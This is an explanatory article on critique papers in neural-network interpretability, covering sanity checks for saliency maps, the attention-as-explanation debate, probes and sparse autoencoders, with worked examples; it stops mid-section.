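# How critique papers were received in explainability and interpretability research

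## What do explanation methods claim, and how can they fail?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Reading the weights does not reveal why the network gave one answer and not another, so researchers in explainability and interpretability (many use the two words interchangeably) build methods for finding out. Since 2018, researchers have also built up a literature testing these methods. Much of it consists of critique papers, whose main result is that a published method, finding or way of evaluating does not show what people thought it showed.

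The critiques concern four families of methods, which one example can introduce. Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative. Given the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", it outputs "positive" with a score of 0.9. The question is why it gave that output.

### Four ways to explain one prediction

A saliency map scores each part of the input by its supposed importance to the output. On a photograph the parts are usually pixels, and the result looks like a ghostly copy of the photograph with some areas lit up. On a review the parts are words, and the map might color "superb" brightly and "the" hardly at all. The simplest recipe takes the network's score for a class, f, and computes its gradient at the input in question:

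w = ∂f(x)/∂x

Each entry of w is the rate at which the score would change if one input number changed by a tiny amount. For each pixel in a color image, the map shows the largest absolute value among the red, green and blue entries (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). People read the bright areas as the evidence behind the decision.

Attention weights come from inside the network. Most modern language models are transformers, which treat a text as a row of positions, one per word or piece of a word, and pass information between them. The network computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector for every position, and multiplies queries with keys to measure how well they match. A function called softmax turns each position's matches into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers are the attention weights, and they set how much each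 position contributes to the next computation. A weight of 0.6 on "superb" can therefore suggest that "superb" influenced the output most. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) gives a stock example in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden and the question is "Where is Sandra?" The model puts its greatest weight on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, which looks like reasoning. But attention operates in many layers, and in the later ones each position already carries a mixture of information from its neighbors, so a weight on the position of "garden" isn't quite a weight on the word.

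A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units take on while it processes an input. To find out whether the review network represents parts of speech, a researcher collects activations for thousands of words, labels each word as noun, verb and so on, and fits

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the fitted numbers, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe labels new words correctly, part of speech is recoverable from the activations. The usual reading goes further, to the conclusion that the network "knows" grammar or even uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, warn against that step, because later layers may never touch the information that a probe decodes.

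A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also trains on another network's activations, but it needs no labels. It rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary D, with a list of strengths z that are mostly zero. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the use of dictionary entries, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. A person, or often a language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. For example, a feature that responds to "superb", "dazzling" and "a triumph" would be labeled "praise". The label usually also implies a causal claim, in this case that strengthening the feature should push the network toward praise.

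### Convincing people and being right

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Most of the later disputes depend on this distinction.

An explanation can be plausible without being correct, and the reverse. Suppose most of the training reviews containing the word "but" happened to be positive, and the network learned to rely on that word. A map that highlights "superb" would then be plausible but wrong, while most readers would mistake a correct map, which highlights "but", for a malfunction. People judge an explanation by whether it matches the words they would have used to classify the review, but the network may use different ones.

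Finding that explanations help people do their jobs better doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model only when the highlights looked sensible, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its predictions. As an example of real danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasons.

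*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) also found a real case. It compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that traces outlines without access to any network. For some methods, the two looked strikingly alike. People expect the important pixels to be on the outline of a bird, so a picture of outlines looks like an explanation of why a network answered "bird". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites another case, from 2021, in which neurons in the language model BERT seemed to stand for a concept, but this turned out to be an artifact of the one dataset that researchers had used to inspect them.

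Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers still focus more on how understandable their explanations are than on whether they are faithful, which favors persuasive explanations over correct ones.

### Why there is usually no answer key

People can read the review and agree that it is positive, but they have no correct answer to check the explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the network well enough to mark explanations right or wrong would not need them. Asking people to underline the important words doesn't solve this, because they underline the words a model ought to use, and an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

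The difficulty also has a mathematical side. Many saliency methods aim for a property called completeness: the importance scores of the parts should add up to the network's output. The example review has eight words and one score, so

a₁ + a₂ + … + a₈ = 0.9

That is one equation with eight unknowns, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it. Designers narrow the choice by adding requirements, such as that a part which never affects the output must score zero. Wang and colleagues consider such requirements desirable but say they may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation. "Importance" also has no rigorous definition. The intuitive definition is causal, and measures the importance of "superb" by how far the score falls when the word is deleted. But the deletion leaves "The plot drags, but the acting is", a broken sentence of a kind that may never have appeared in the network's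 training data, so the fall could come from the missing praise or from the broken grammar.

For years, developers of saliency maps evaluated them by eye. According to Chaszczewicz, the SmoothGrad paper, which introduced a method that averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, says that there was no ground truth to measure against and that it therefore followed earlier work in comparing maps visually. Some researchers have since built artificial datasets in which they choose the features that matter, but a method that does well on these datasets may not do well on real data.

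The remaining measures of faithfulness are indirect. One test is to delete the highest-scoring words and check that the prediction changes. Another is to check that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results depending on the task and the model. It treats how to validate faithfulness as an open problem.

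### Negative controls

Even without known correct answers, a researcher can check whether a method finds something where there is nothing to find. Laboratory scientists do this with a negative control, running the whole procedure on a sample that lacks what they are looking for. In a famous example from 2009, brain-imaging researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported spots in the salmon's brain that predicted emotional situations. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

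Interpretability researchers use two versions of the idea, sanity checks and random baselines. A sanity check is a test that any valid method should pass. Adebayo and colleagues proposed comparing a trained network's saliency map with the map produced after the network's weights are replaced with random values. They also proposed comparing it with the map from a copy trained on shuffled labels. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change substantially. A random baseline is used for methods that produce a score. Researchers repeat the analysis with the learned parts replaced by random ones to see what score arises without any learning.

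*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a random baseline that fits the film-review example closely. The researchers trained probes to read positive or negative sentiment from each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences from IMDb reviews. At every layer the probes beat random guessing by a wide margin, which many papers would have reported as a finding. Then the researchers gave BERT new random weights 100 times over and trained probes on each of the random networks. They computed

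p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (100 + 1)

A small p-value means that random networks rarely match the trained one. No layer of the trained BERT was statistically distinguishable from the random versions, although the later layers showed a rising trend. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, and a probe can learn from labeled examples which numbers go with praise.

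If a map stays the same when everything the network learned is removed, the map does not depend on what the network learned, and it can't help with a task that does, such as debugging. People can accept this without agreeing on what a good explanation is. However, the result holds only for the setup that the researchers tested. Chaszczewicz, drawing on work by Yona and Greenfeld, argues that a failed randomization check does not establish that a method ignores weights in general, since the network's architecture and the particular task can produce explanation-like pictures by themselves. Similarly, a probe that does no better than its random baseline doesn't show that the information is absent. In a companion experiment on parts of speech, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes much of the random networks' success to information that was already in each word's representation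 and was preserved through the random layers. The probe's result therefore counts against the claim that the trained layers produced the information.

Passing a weight-randomization check proves much less than failing one. A program could scramble a network's weights into one long number and use it to pick which words to color. New weights would give new colors, so the program would pass the check without explaining anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient.

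*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether labels for SAE features have causal support. The researchers trained SAEs at four places in two small language models and matched each feature with the next word that most often went with its activity. They accepted the match if the word appeared more than four times as often as its base rate. This test rejected all 16 dummy features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features. The researchers then removed accepted features one at a time and measured whether the model got worse specifically at predicting the matched word. It did for 45% of the 405 features in the comparison, against 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels therefore carry information, but more than half of the accepted ones had no causal support. Some of those may be sound features that the removal test was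 too crude to confirm.

Critique papers are easier to write than vindications because one counterexample disproves a claim that a method is faithful, whereas a proof would have to cover an enormous range of inputs. By 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg were already tired of the steady run of papers showing that yet another method is not strictly faithful. They argued that every explanation simplifies, so every method must fail somewhere, and called such papers "unproductive". They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

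### Adversarial examples and academic rewards

Research on adversarial examples, another branch of machine learning, has its own tradition of showing that published methods fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, such as a photograph of a dog that is labeled "ostrich" after pixel changes too faint to notice. A defense is a method that its developers claim makes a classifier resist such inputs. An adaptive attack tests a defense using an attack designed with knowledge of how that defense works. Researchers broke many published defenses this way. In this field the correct answer is known, because the altered photograph still shows a dog, and anyone can run the classifier to see whether it gives the wrong label.

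Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the best known. Referees score the submissions and the organizers accept a minority, in recent years typically between a fifth and a third. A few percent of submissions earn a spotlight or a full talk, and a handful win awards. Citations weigh heavily in hiring and promotion, but they are an ambiguous sign of a critique's influence, because researchers can cite it in one sentence and go on using the method it criticizes. Much interpretability research is also published informally. Companies post research on their own websites, and many researchers write for forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers vote and comment and no referee decides what appears. In their chart of the field, Barez and colleagues use one color for formally published work and another for work without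 peer review. Conference prizes therefore reflect only part of the recognition that work in the field receives.

Critique papers compete for all of this with papers that offer something new. Were the critics of explanation methods rewarded, and did they fare as well as the people who broke defenses? Did interpretability researchers and laboratories change their work after the critiques were published?

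## What did randomization tests show about saliency maps?

By 2017 researchers had many recipes for saliency maps, and different recipes often gave quite different pictures for the same network and photograph. These are the ones at the center of the dispute:

- The gradient map shows how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes.
- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
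- Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and turns it step by step into the photograph. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.
- Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation itself. A computer works out a gradient backward, from the output through each layer to the pixels, and this method throws away the negative values as it goes. The pictures look much cleaner.
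- GradCAM takes its gradients at the last convolutional layer, which still has a rough spatial layout, and gives a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that heat map by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, looked for methods that respond to things the network ignores. They trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they built a twin for digits whose pixels ran from −1 to 0. The twin had the same weights, and differed only in the constants that its first layer adds:

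b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

where m is the shift in pixel values. The new constants cancel the shift, so the two networks give identical outputs for every digit, and a reliable method should give identical maps. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps did match. The gradient × input maps did not, because the shifted pixel values go straight into the multiplication. Integrated gradients matched with a black baseline but not with a baseline of zeros. When the researchers used a shift in the shape of a checkered pattern, it failed with both, and the pattern showed up in the map.

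In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used adversarial examples to test saliency maps. They searched for invisible changes to a photograph that moved the map's bright areas without changing the prediction. In one case, the highlights moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. They also tried random changes of the same size on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods were broken. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, so it can be correct both before and after the change, in which case the network is fragile rather than the method.

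Neither test measures whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation easily passed the pixel-shift test but did worst on the randomization test, which does measure this.

### Replacing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues, a team from Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley, presented *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* as a spotlight at NeurIPS 2018. They begin with a model small enough to check by hand:

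f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient of this function is (w₁, w₂), so the gradient map changes with the weights and automatically passes the randomization test. Replacing weights of 3 and −1 with random weights of −0.5 and 2 changes the map from (3, −1) to (−0.5, 2). Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). For the input (5, 0), that is (15, 0) with the original weights and (−2.5, 0) with the random ones. The first value changes, but the dark pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Part of the picture therefore stays the same under any randomization, and much of the later argument depends on this.

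Adebayo and colleagues randomized the networks' weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output layer and recomputing the maps after each step, until no learned weights remained. In the other version, they randomized only a single layer, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. They used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomized it in 17 stages. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one not, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

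They compared the maps before and after with several measures:

- Spearman rank correlation puts the pixels of each map in order of score and checks whether the two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it once with the plus and minus signs and once without.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern.
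- The histogram of gradients records which way the edges run in each small block of a picture, and the researchers correlated these records.

To interpret these scores, they also compared real maps with random noise. Those comparisons scored within 0.005 of zero on every measure, so a high score does indicate resemblance.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed as the network's weights were randomized. The guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not change on any network or dataset, even with no learned weights left. In another experiment, on an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, guided backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps for a trained network and an entirely random one.

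These verdicts involved some judgment. On Inception v3, GradCAM and the two failing methods had the highest SSIM scores, so by this measure GradCAM's maps had hardly changed either. The paper still counts GradCAM as a pass.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. After several blocks of the network were randomized, a viewer could still make out the bird in the test photograph, and the rank correlation between the original and new maps stayed high if the signs of the values were ignored. With signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

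### The argument over signs

The split result came out of an exchange earlier that year. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), had made the much broader claim that random networks produce maps visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, objected in *A Note about* (the full title goes on to repeat the workshop paper's). They traced the result for their method to two choices in the analysis.

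One choice was to drop the signs, so that a pixel counting strongly for the digit 8 looked the same as one counting strongly against it. The other was to include the black pixels. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score zero for any network, like the dark pixel in the linear example. Shared zeros raise a rank correlation: two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation of more than 0.8 if the same half of the entries in each is replaced with zeros.

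Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they dropped the signs and counted only the non-black pixels, it leveled off at around 0.4, which is about what chance produces on this measure, since two random vectors multiplied by the same digit have an average correlation of 0.42. They had tested one method on one dataset, and they said they had not shown such methods to be trustworthy.

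The NeurIPS paper reports the correlation both ways and drops the blanket claim. It keeps the part of the complaint about pictures, which seems right, because people look at the pictures and a common way of drawing them ignores the signs. When the researchers multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure still dominated the result, especially when the background was black. An analyst could easily mistake such a picture for an explanation. Sundararajan and Taly largely agreed that careless visualization can lose the information in the scores. The scores from integrated gradients do depend on the network, but the usual picture hides most of that dependence.

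### Training on wrong labels

A network with random weights is unlike any that people would use. The label test avoids this problem by comparing two trained networks. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a 7 might be labeled 2, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

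Suppose someone randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans, trained a network on them, and got the same explanations as from a network trained on the real diagnoses. Those explanations could hardly reflect the relation between scans and diagnoses.

The maps from the gradient, its noise-averaged variant SmoothGrad, and GradCAM changed substantially. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient × input also kept the digit's shape, though many of their values changed sign.

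On MNIST, this test is weaker evidence than it seems. A network that memorizes digits with shuffled labels still has to rely on the digit's pixels, because the rest of the image is black. A saliency map that highlights the digit is therefore not obviously wrong, even for that network.

### Why the maps look like outlines

In the 2018 paper's comparison with an edge detector, guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps that looked most like plain outlines. These methods also barely responded to randomization. The resemblance alone proves little, because a good classifier may well rely on edges.

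Adebayo and colleagues worked out where outlines could come from in a network with a single layer. It slides a 3×3 filter w over the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m each running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 if the filter's result at that place was positive and 0 if it wasn't. So the gradient depends only on which of nine neighboring units are switched on. In a patch of clear sky all nine do the same thing and every pixel gets the same gradient. Along the edge of a wing, some units are on and others off, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The outline appears even if the filter is random. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

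*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, because it discards negative values during the backward pass through a network with local connections. Its saliency maps look clean because they are close to copies of the input, and they hardly depend on the class they are supposed to explain.

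Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) then found that the problem was wider. In *When Explanations Lie*, they tested eight methods that alter the backward calculation, and seven ignored the later layers. These included most versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a popular method that passes a "relevance" score backward from the output. The exception was DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix.

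For several of these methods, the cause is that each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative numbers. Suppose each layer sends 75% of a unit's score to one of two units below and 25% to the other. A "cat" score of (1, 0) becomes (0.75, 0.25), then (0.625, 0.375), and after ten layers about (0.5005, 0.4995). A "dog" score of (0, 1) ends up almost the same, because without negative numbers nothing cancels. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of such tables converge in this way under fairly general conditions. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, one common version of LRP gave nearly the same map for either answer. Across 200 ImageNet images, the affected methods had an SSIM close to 1 between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

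Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the 2018 paper's code, which had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps unchanged when the early layers changed. The claim that these maps never change was therefore too strong. They are insensitive to the later layers, though, which is still a problem because the final layer determines whether the output is "cat" or "dog".

### Did the choice of pictures decide the result?

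Sixt and colleagues argued that few people had noticed that some saliency maps ignore the class because each picture in the standard image collections has only one kind of object, so these maps still highlight the right object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used much the same observation to criticize the sanity check.

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network of a suitable design already responds to the digit, and a trained network should too, so the maps from both will reasonably highlight it. Their similarity therefore doesn't show whether the method depends on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld explained this in terms of causal inference. The task confounds the comparison because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. They said that isolating the effect of the network requires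 varying the task.

They designed tasks where a trained network should rely on parts of the image that an untrained one would not. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks, even on ordinary digits.

In another task they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the digits. They trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy, and its maps highlighted the object it was trained to name. They also pasted together pairs of small ImageNet photographs, only one of which determined the label, and their network labeled about 77% of the pairs correctly. For a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, this network's guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, whereas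 the maps from an untrained network and from one without the extra training highlighted both halves.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't show that it is a good guide to ordinary classifiers, where the original failures occurred. The evidence is also mostly example maps judged by eye, a habit the 2018 paper warned about. The results don't conflict with the work on later layers, because the trained and random networks in these experiments differ in every layer, so a method that depends only on the early layers could still give different maps. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on it. But they object that when the randomization check is done carefully, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass, so the check gives no reason to prefer one over the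 other.

### What randomization leaves behind

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, which the randomization check had put near the bottom along with guided backpropagation. For the other test, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the patches that each map scored highest with blurred copies, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients by a wide margin.

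One reason, they argued, is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A method that ignored the network and printed random dots would thus get a nearly perfect score for "changing" when the weights change. Gradients in deep networks are notoriously noisy, so they benefit from this as well.

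The other reason is that randomizing a network from the top leaves the lower layers with everything they learned. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to survive. Random weights are as likely to be large for a weakly active unit as for a strongly active one, so the strongly active units usually still contribute most. Binder and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that a less active group of units contributes more than a more active one. It gives roughly 3% for two groups of equal size when one is ten times as active as the other.

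Many modern networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it back afterward. Randomizing the layer changes only one part of the sum:

f(x) ≈ A(x; random weights) + B(x)

In an experiment with ResNet-34, a residual network, randomizing a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original scores. If the network's output has hardly changed, its explanation shouldn't change much either, so a method could do better on the randomization test only by becoming less faithful to the network.

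This argument is convincing against ranking methods by the size of the change, but less so as a defense of guided backpropagation. Binder and colleagues admit that the blurring test is also flawed, because it gives the network images unlike any in its training data. Blurring the outlines of the main object would probably hurt almost any classifier, so a plain edge detector might also have done well, but their comparison did not include one. They recommend using the check more narrowly, as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the map at all.

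### Repairing the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the procedure of the randomization test while keeping its basic idea. They randomized layers from the bottom up, so that no trained layers remained below the randomized ones to pass on what they had learned, and they dealt with noise in two ways.

The "smooth" version of the test averaged the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing the trained and randomized networks. Averaging removes much of the noise that had made the gradient methods look more sensitive to randomization. The similarity scores of these methods rose sharply, whereas those of guided backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. On these numbers, noise accounts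 for a fairly small part of the original difference between methods.

Their "efficient" version does away with comparing pictures. It measures how disordered each map is, using the entropy ξ of its scores, and calculates the relative increase after randomization of the whole network:

q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The idea is that a randomized network should produce a less informative map than a trained one. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. But in some settings a map of random numbers, which should always rank last, scored slightly higher than GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

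Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability by checking whether their results held up under small disturbances and responded to large ones. In all 16 combinations of data, network and methods, at least one of the repaired versions scored higher than the original. But many of the differences were within the margin of error, and the best score was 0.74 out of 1.

### Which conclusions still stand?

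None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. The warning against judging maps by eye has also held up, and the replies strengthened it, because numerical measures turned out to mislead people as well. Chaszczewicz adds that even a perfect measure wouldn't solve the problem if users keep judging the maps by eye.

The verdicts on particular methods have changed more:

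| Method | Verdict in 2018 | After the later work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Depends on the weights, but noise exaggerates how much the map changes |
| GradCAM | Passed | Still responds to randomization, but ranks below random maps in some settings of the entropy test |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Mixed | The signed scores depend on the weights, and pictures without signs can hide it |
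| Guided backpropagation | Failed | Largely ignores later layers, but gives different maps on tasks designed to separate trained from random networks |
| Guided GradCAM | Failed | The same coding error affected its original result |

Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested changed at least somewhat under randomization, so all of them pass the yes-or-no version of the check. That version is now the easiest to defend, but it rules out almost no methods. The 2018 results are no longer a good reason to choose the gradient over guided backpropagation in general. However, guided backpropagation and most versions of LRP fail to distinguish between classes, which is still a serious objection for someone who wants to know why a network answered "cat" and not "dog". Both the mathematics of the methods and the randomization scores support this objection.

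A more recent paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), defends these methods by changing what they are claimed to show. It argues that the maps reveal which information from the image the network uses, and should not be read as importance scores for pixels. The paper compares maps from successive layers to find where a mistake arises. In one example, a network misclassified a pair of sunglasses after giving too much weight to the legs of the glasses. This may well be a good use for the maps, but it gives up the claim that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* set out to test, that the bright pixels are the ones that mattered for the answer.

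## Do attention weights explain predictions?

After a network produces its answer, a saliency method estimates which parts of the input mattered. For text, attention weights seemed to make this estimate unnecessary, because the network computes them while producing its answer, and anyone can display them by shading the words of a sentence. By the late 2010s, researchers routinely used this shading to debug models, justify predictions to users and look for gender bias. Three conference papers in 2019 debated whether attention weights show why a network gave its answer, and dozens more papers followed.

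### Two conditions for an explanation

When Jain and Wallace wrote *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), they knew of no formal test of whether attention weights explain predictions. Wallace had himself co-authored a 2016 paper that presented attention as a source of interpretability. The 2019 paper proposed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

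Most of their results concern BiLSTMs, a common type of network for text at the time. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector hₜ for each position t. It carries information along as it reads, so each vector also reflects the surrounding words. An attention layer then gives each position a weight αₜ, and the network computes

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

where θ is a list of learned numbers and σ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Jain and Wallace trained such networks to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital records. They also trained some to answer questions about a passage, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

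For the first condition, they compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation on the same scale as Spearman's, which checks whether two methods rank each pair of words in the same order. Between attention and gradients, τ averaged 0.37 on film reviews, so a little over two thirds of the pairs were in the same order. It was about 0.1 on a task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better. When the researchers replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

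### Searching for different weights

To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors hₜ fixed and changed the weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had started with a very large weight.

Then, for each text, they used an optimizer to search for weights as different as possible from the originals while changing the predicted score by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that give weight to entirely different words.

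The sentence "The acting is superb" shows how this works, using invented numbers. Multiplying θ by each vector gives the evidence for "positive" at that position:

| | The | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, θ · hₜ | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Original attention | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Attention after the search | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the original weights, the evidence averages 2.26 and the score is σ(2.26) ≈ 0.9055. Putting all the weight on "The" would lower the score to 0.881, which exceeds the 0.01 limit on changes to the score. Putting it all on "is" gives 0.900, which is within the limit. The divergence between these weights and the original ones is 0.59, close to the maximum. The two predictions are practically the same, but a heat map of the original weights would suggest that the network relied on "superb", while a heat map of the new weights would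 suggest that it relied on "is".

The search succeeds here because the BiLSTM has spread the information in "superb" across the whole sentence. If the encoder had encoded each word separately, the evidence might be 0, 0.1, 0 and 2.8. The original weights would still give a prediction of about 0.90, but moving all the weight to "is" would give σ(0) = 0.5.

The search often found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible. One scathing film review got a score of 0.01 with most of the attention on "waste", and the same score with the attention on "was". The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. Changing the weights on records classed as diabetic did change the prediction, probably because it depends on a few telltale words in such cases. Jain and Wallace concluded that nobody should present a heat map of attention as showing which words were responsible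 for an output.

### Erasing the most important items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard. They asked only whether the weights identify the important vectors at the attention layer, regardless of which words the encoder had mixed into those vectors. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. The classifiers predicted the rating of a review or the topic of a question, choosing from five or ten categories.

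Erasing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random item, which is some evidence that attention weights explain predictions. But in 84–90% of cases neither erasure changed the decision, even though these networks typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. This is partly because the text is redundant. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences.

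Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should change the decision after few erasures. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order. In every network with an encoder, though, ranking by gradients needed fewer erasures than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the explanation that the encoder's mixing causes much of the trouble. Serrano and Smith called attention a noisy predictor of importance, a milder verdict than Jain and Wallace's title.

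### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter, two researchers at Georgia Tech, wrote the best-known defense, first as a blog post and then as a conference paper, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Wiegreffe had co-written one of the papers that Jain and Wallace listed as claiming that attention provides interpretability. The exchange was friendly. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the blog post, and each pair thanked the other in print.

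Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing, but they objected to the search because it ignored how a network produces attention weights. A network uses one set of learned parameters to produce the weights for every text. The search chose new weights for each text separately, so it never showed that any network would produce them. The search was also easy, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens (words or punctuation marks), and there are countless ways to combine 179 numbers into one score.

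They proposed four tests of their own, using BiLSTMs and six of the original classification tasks.

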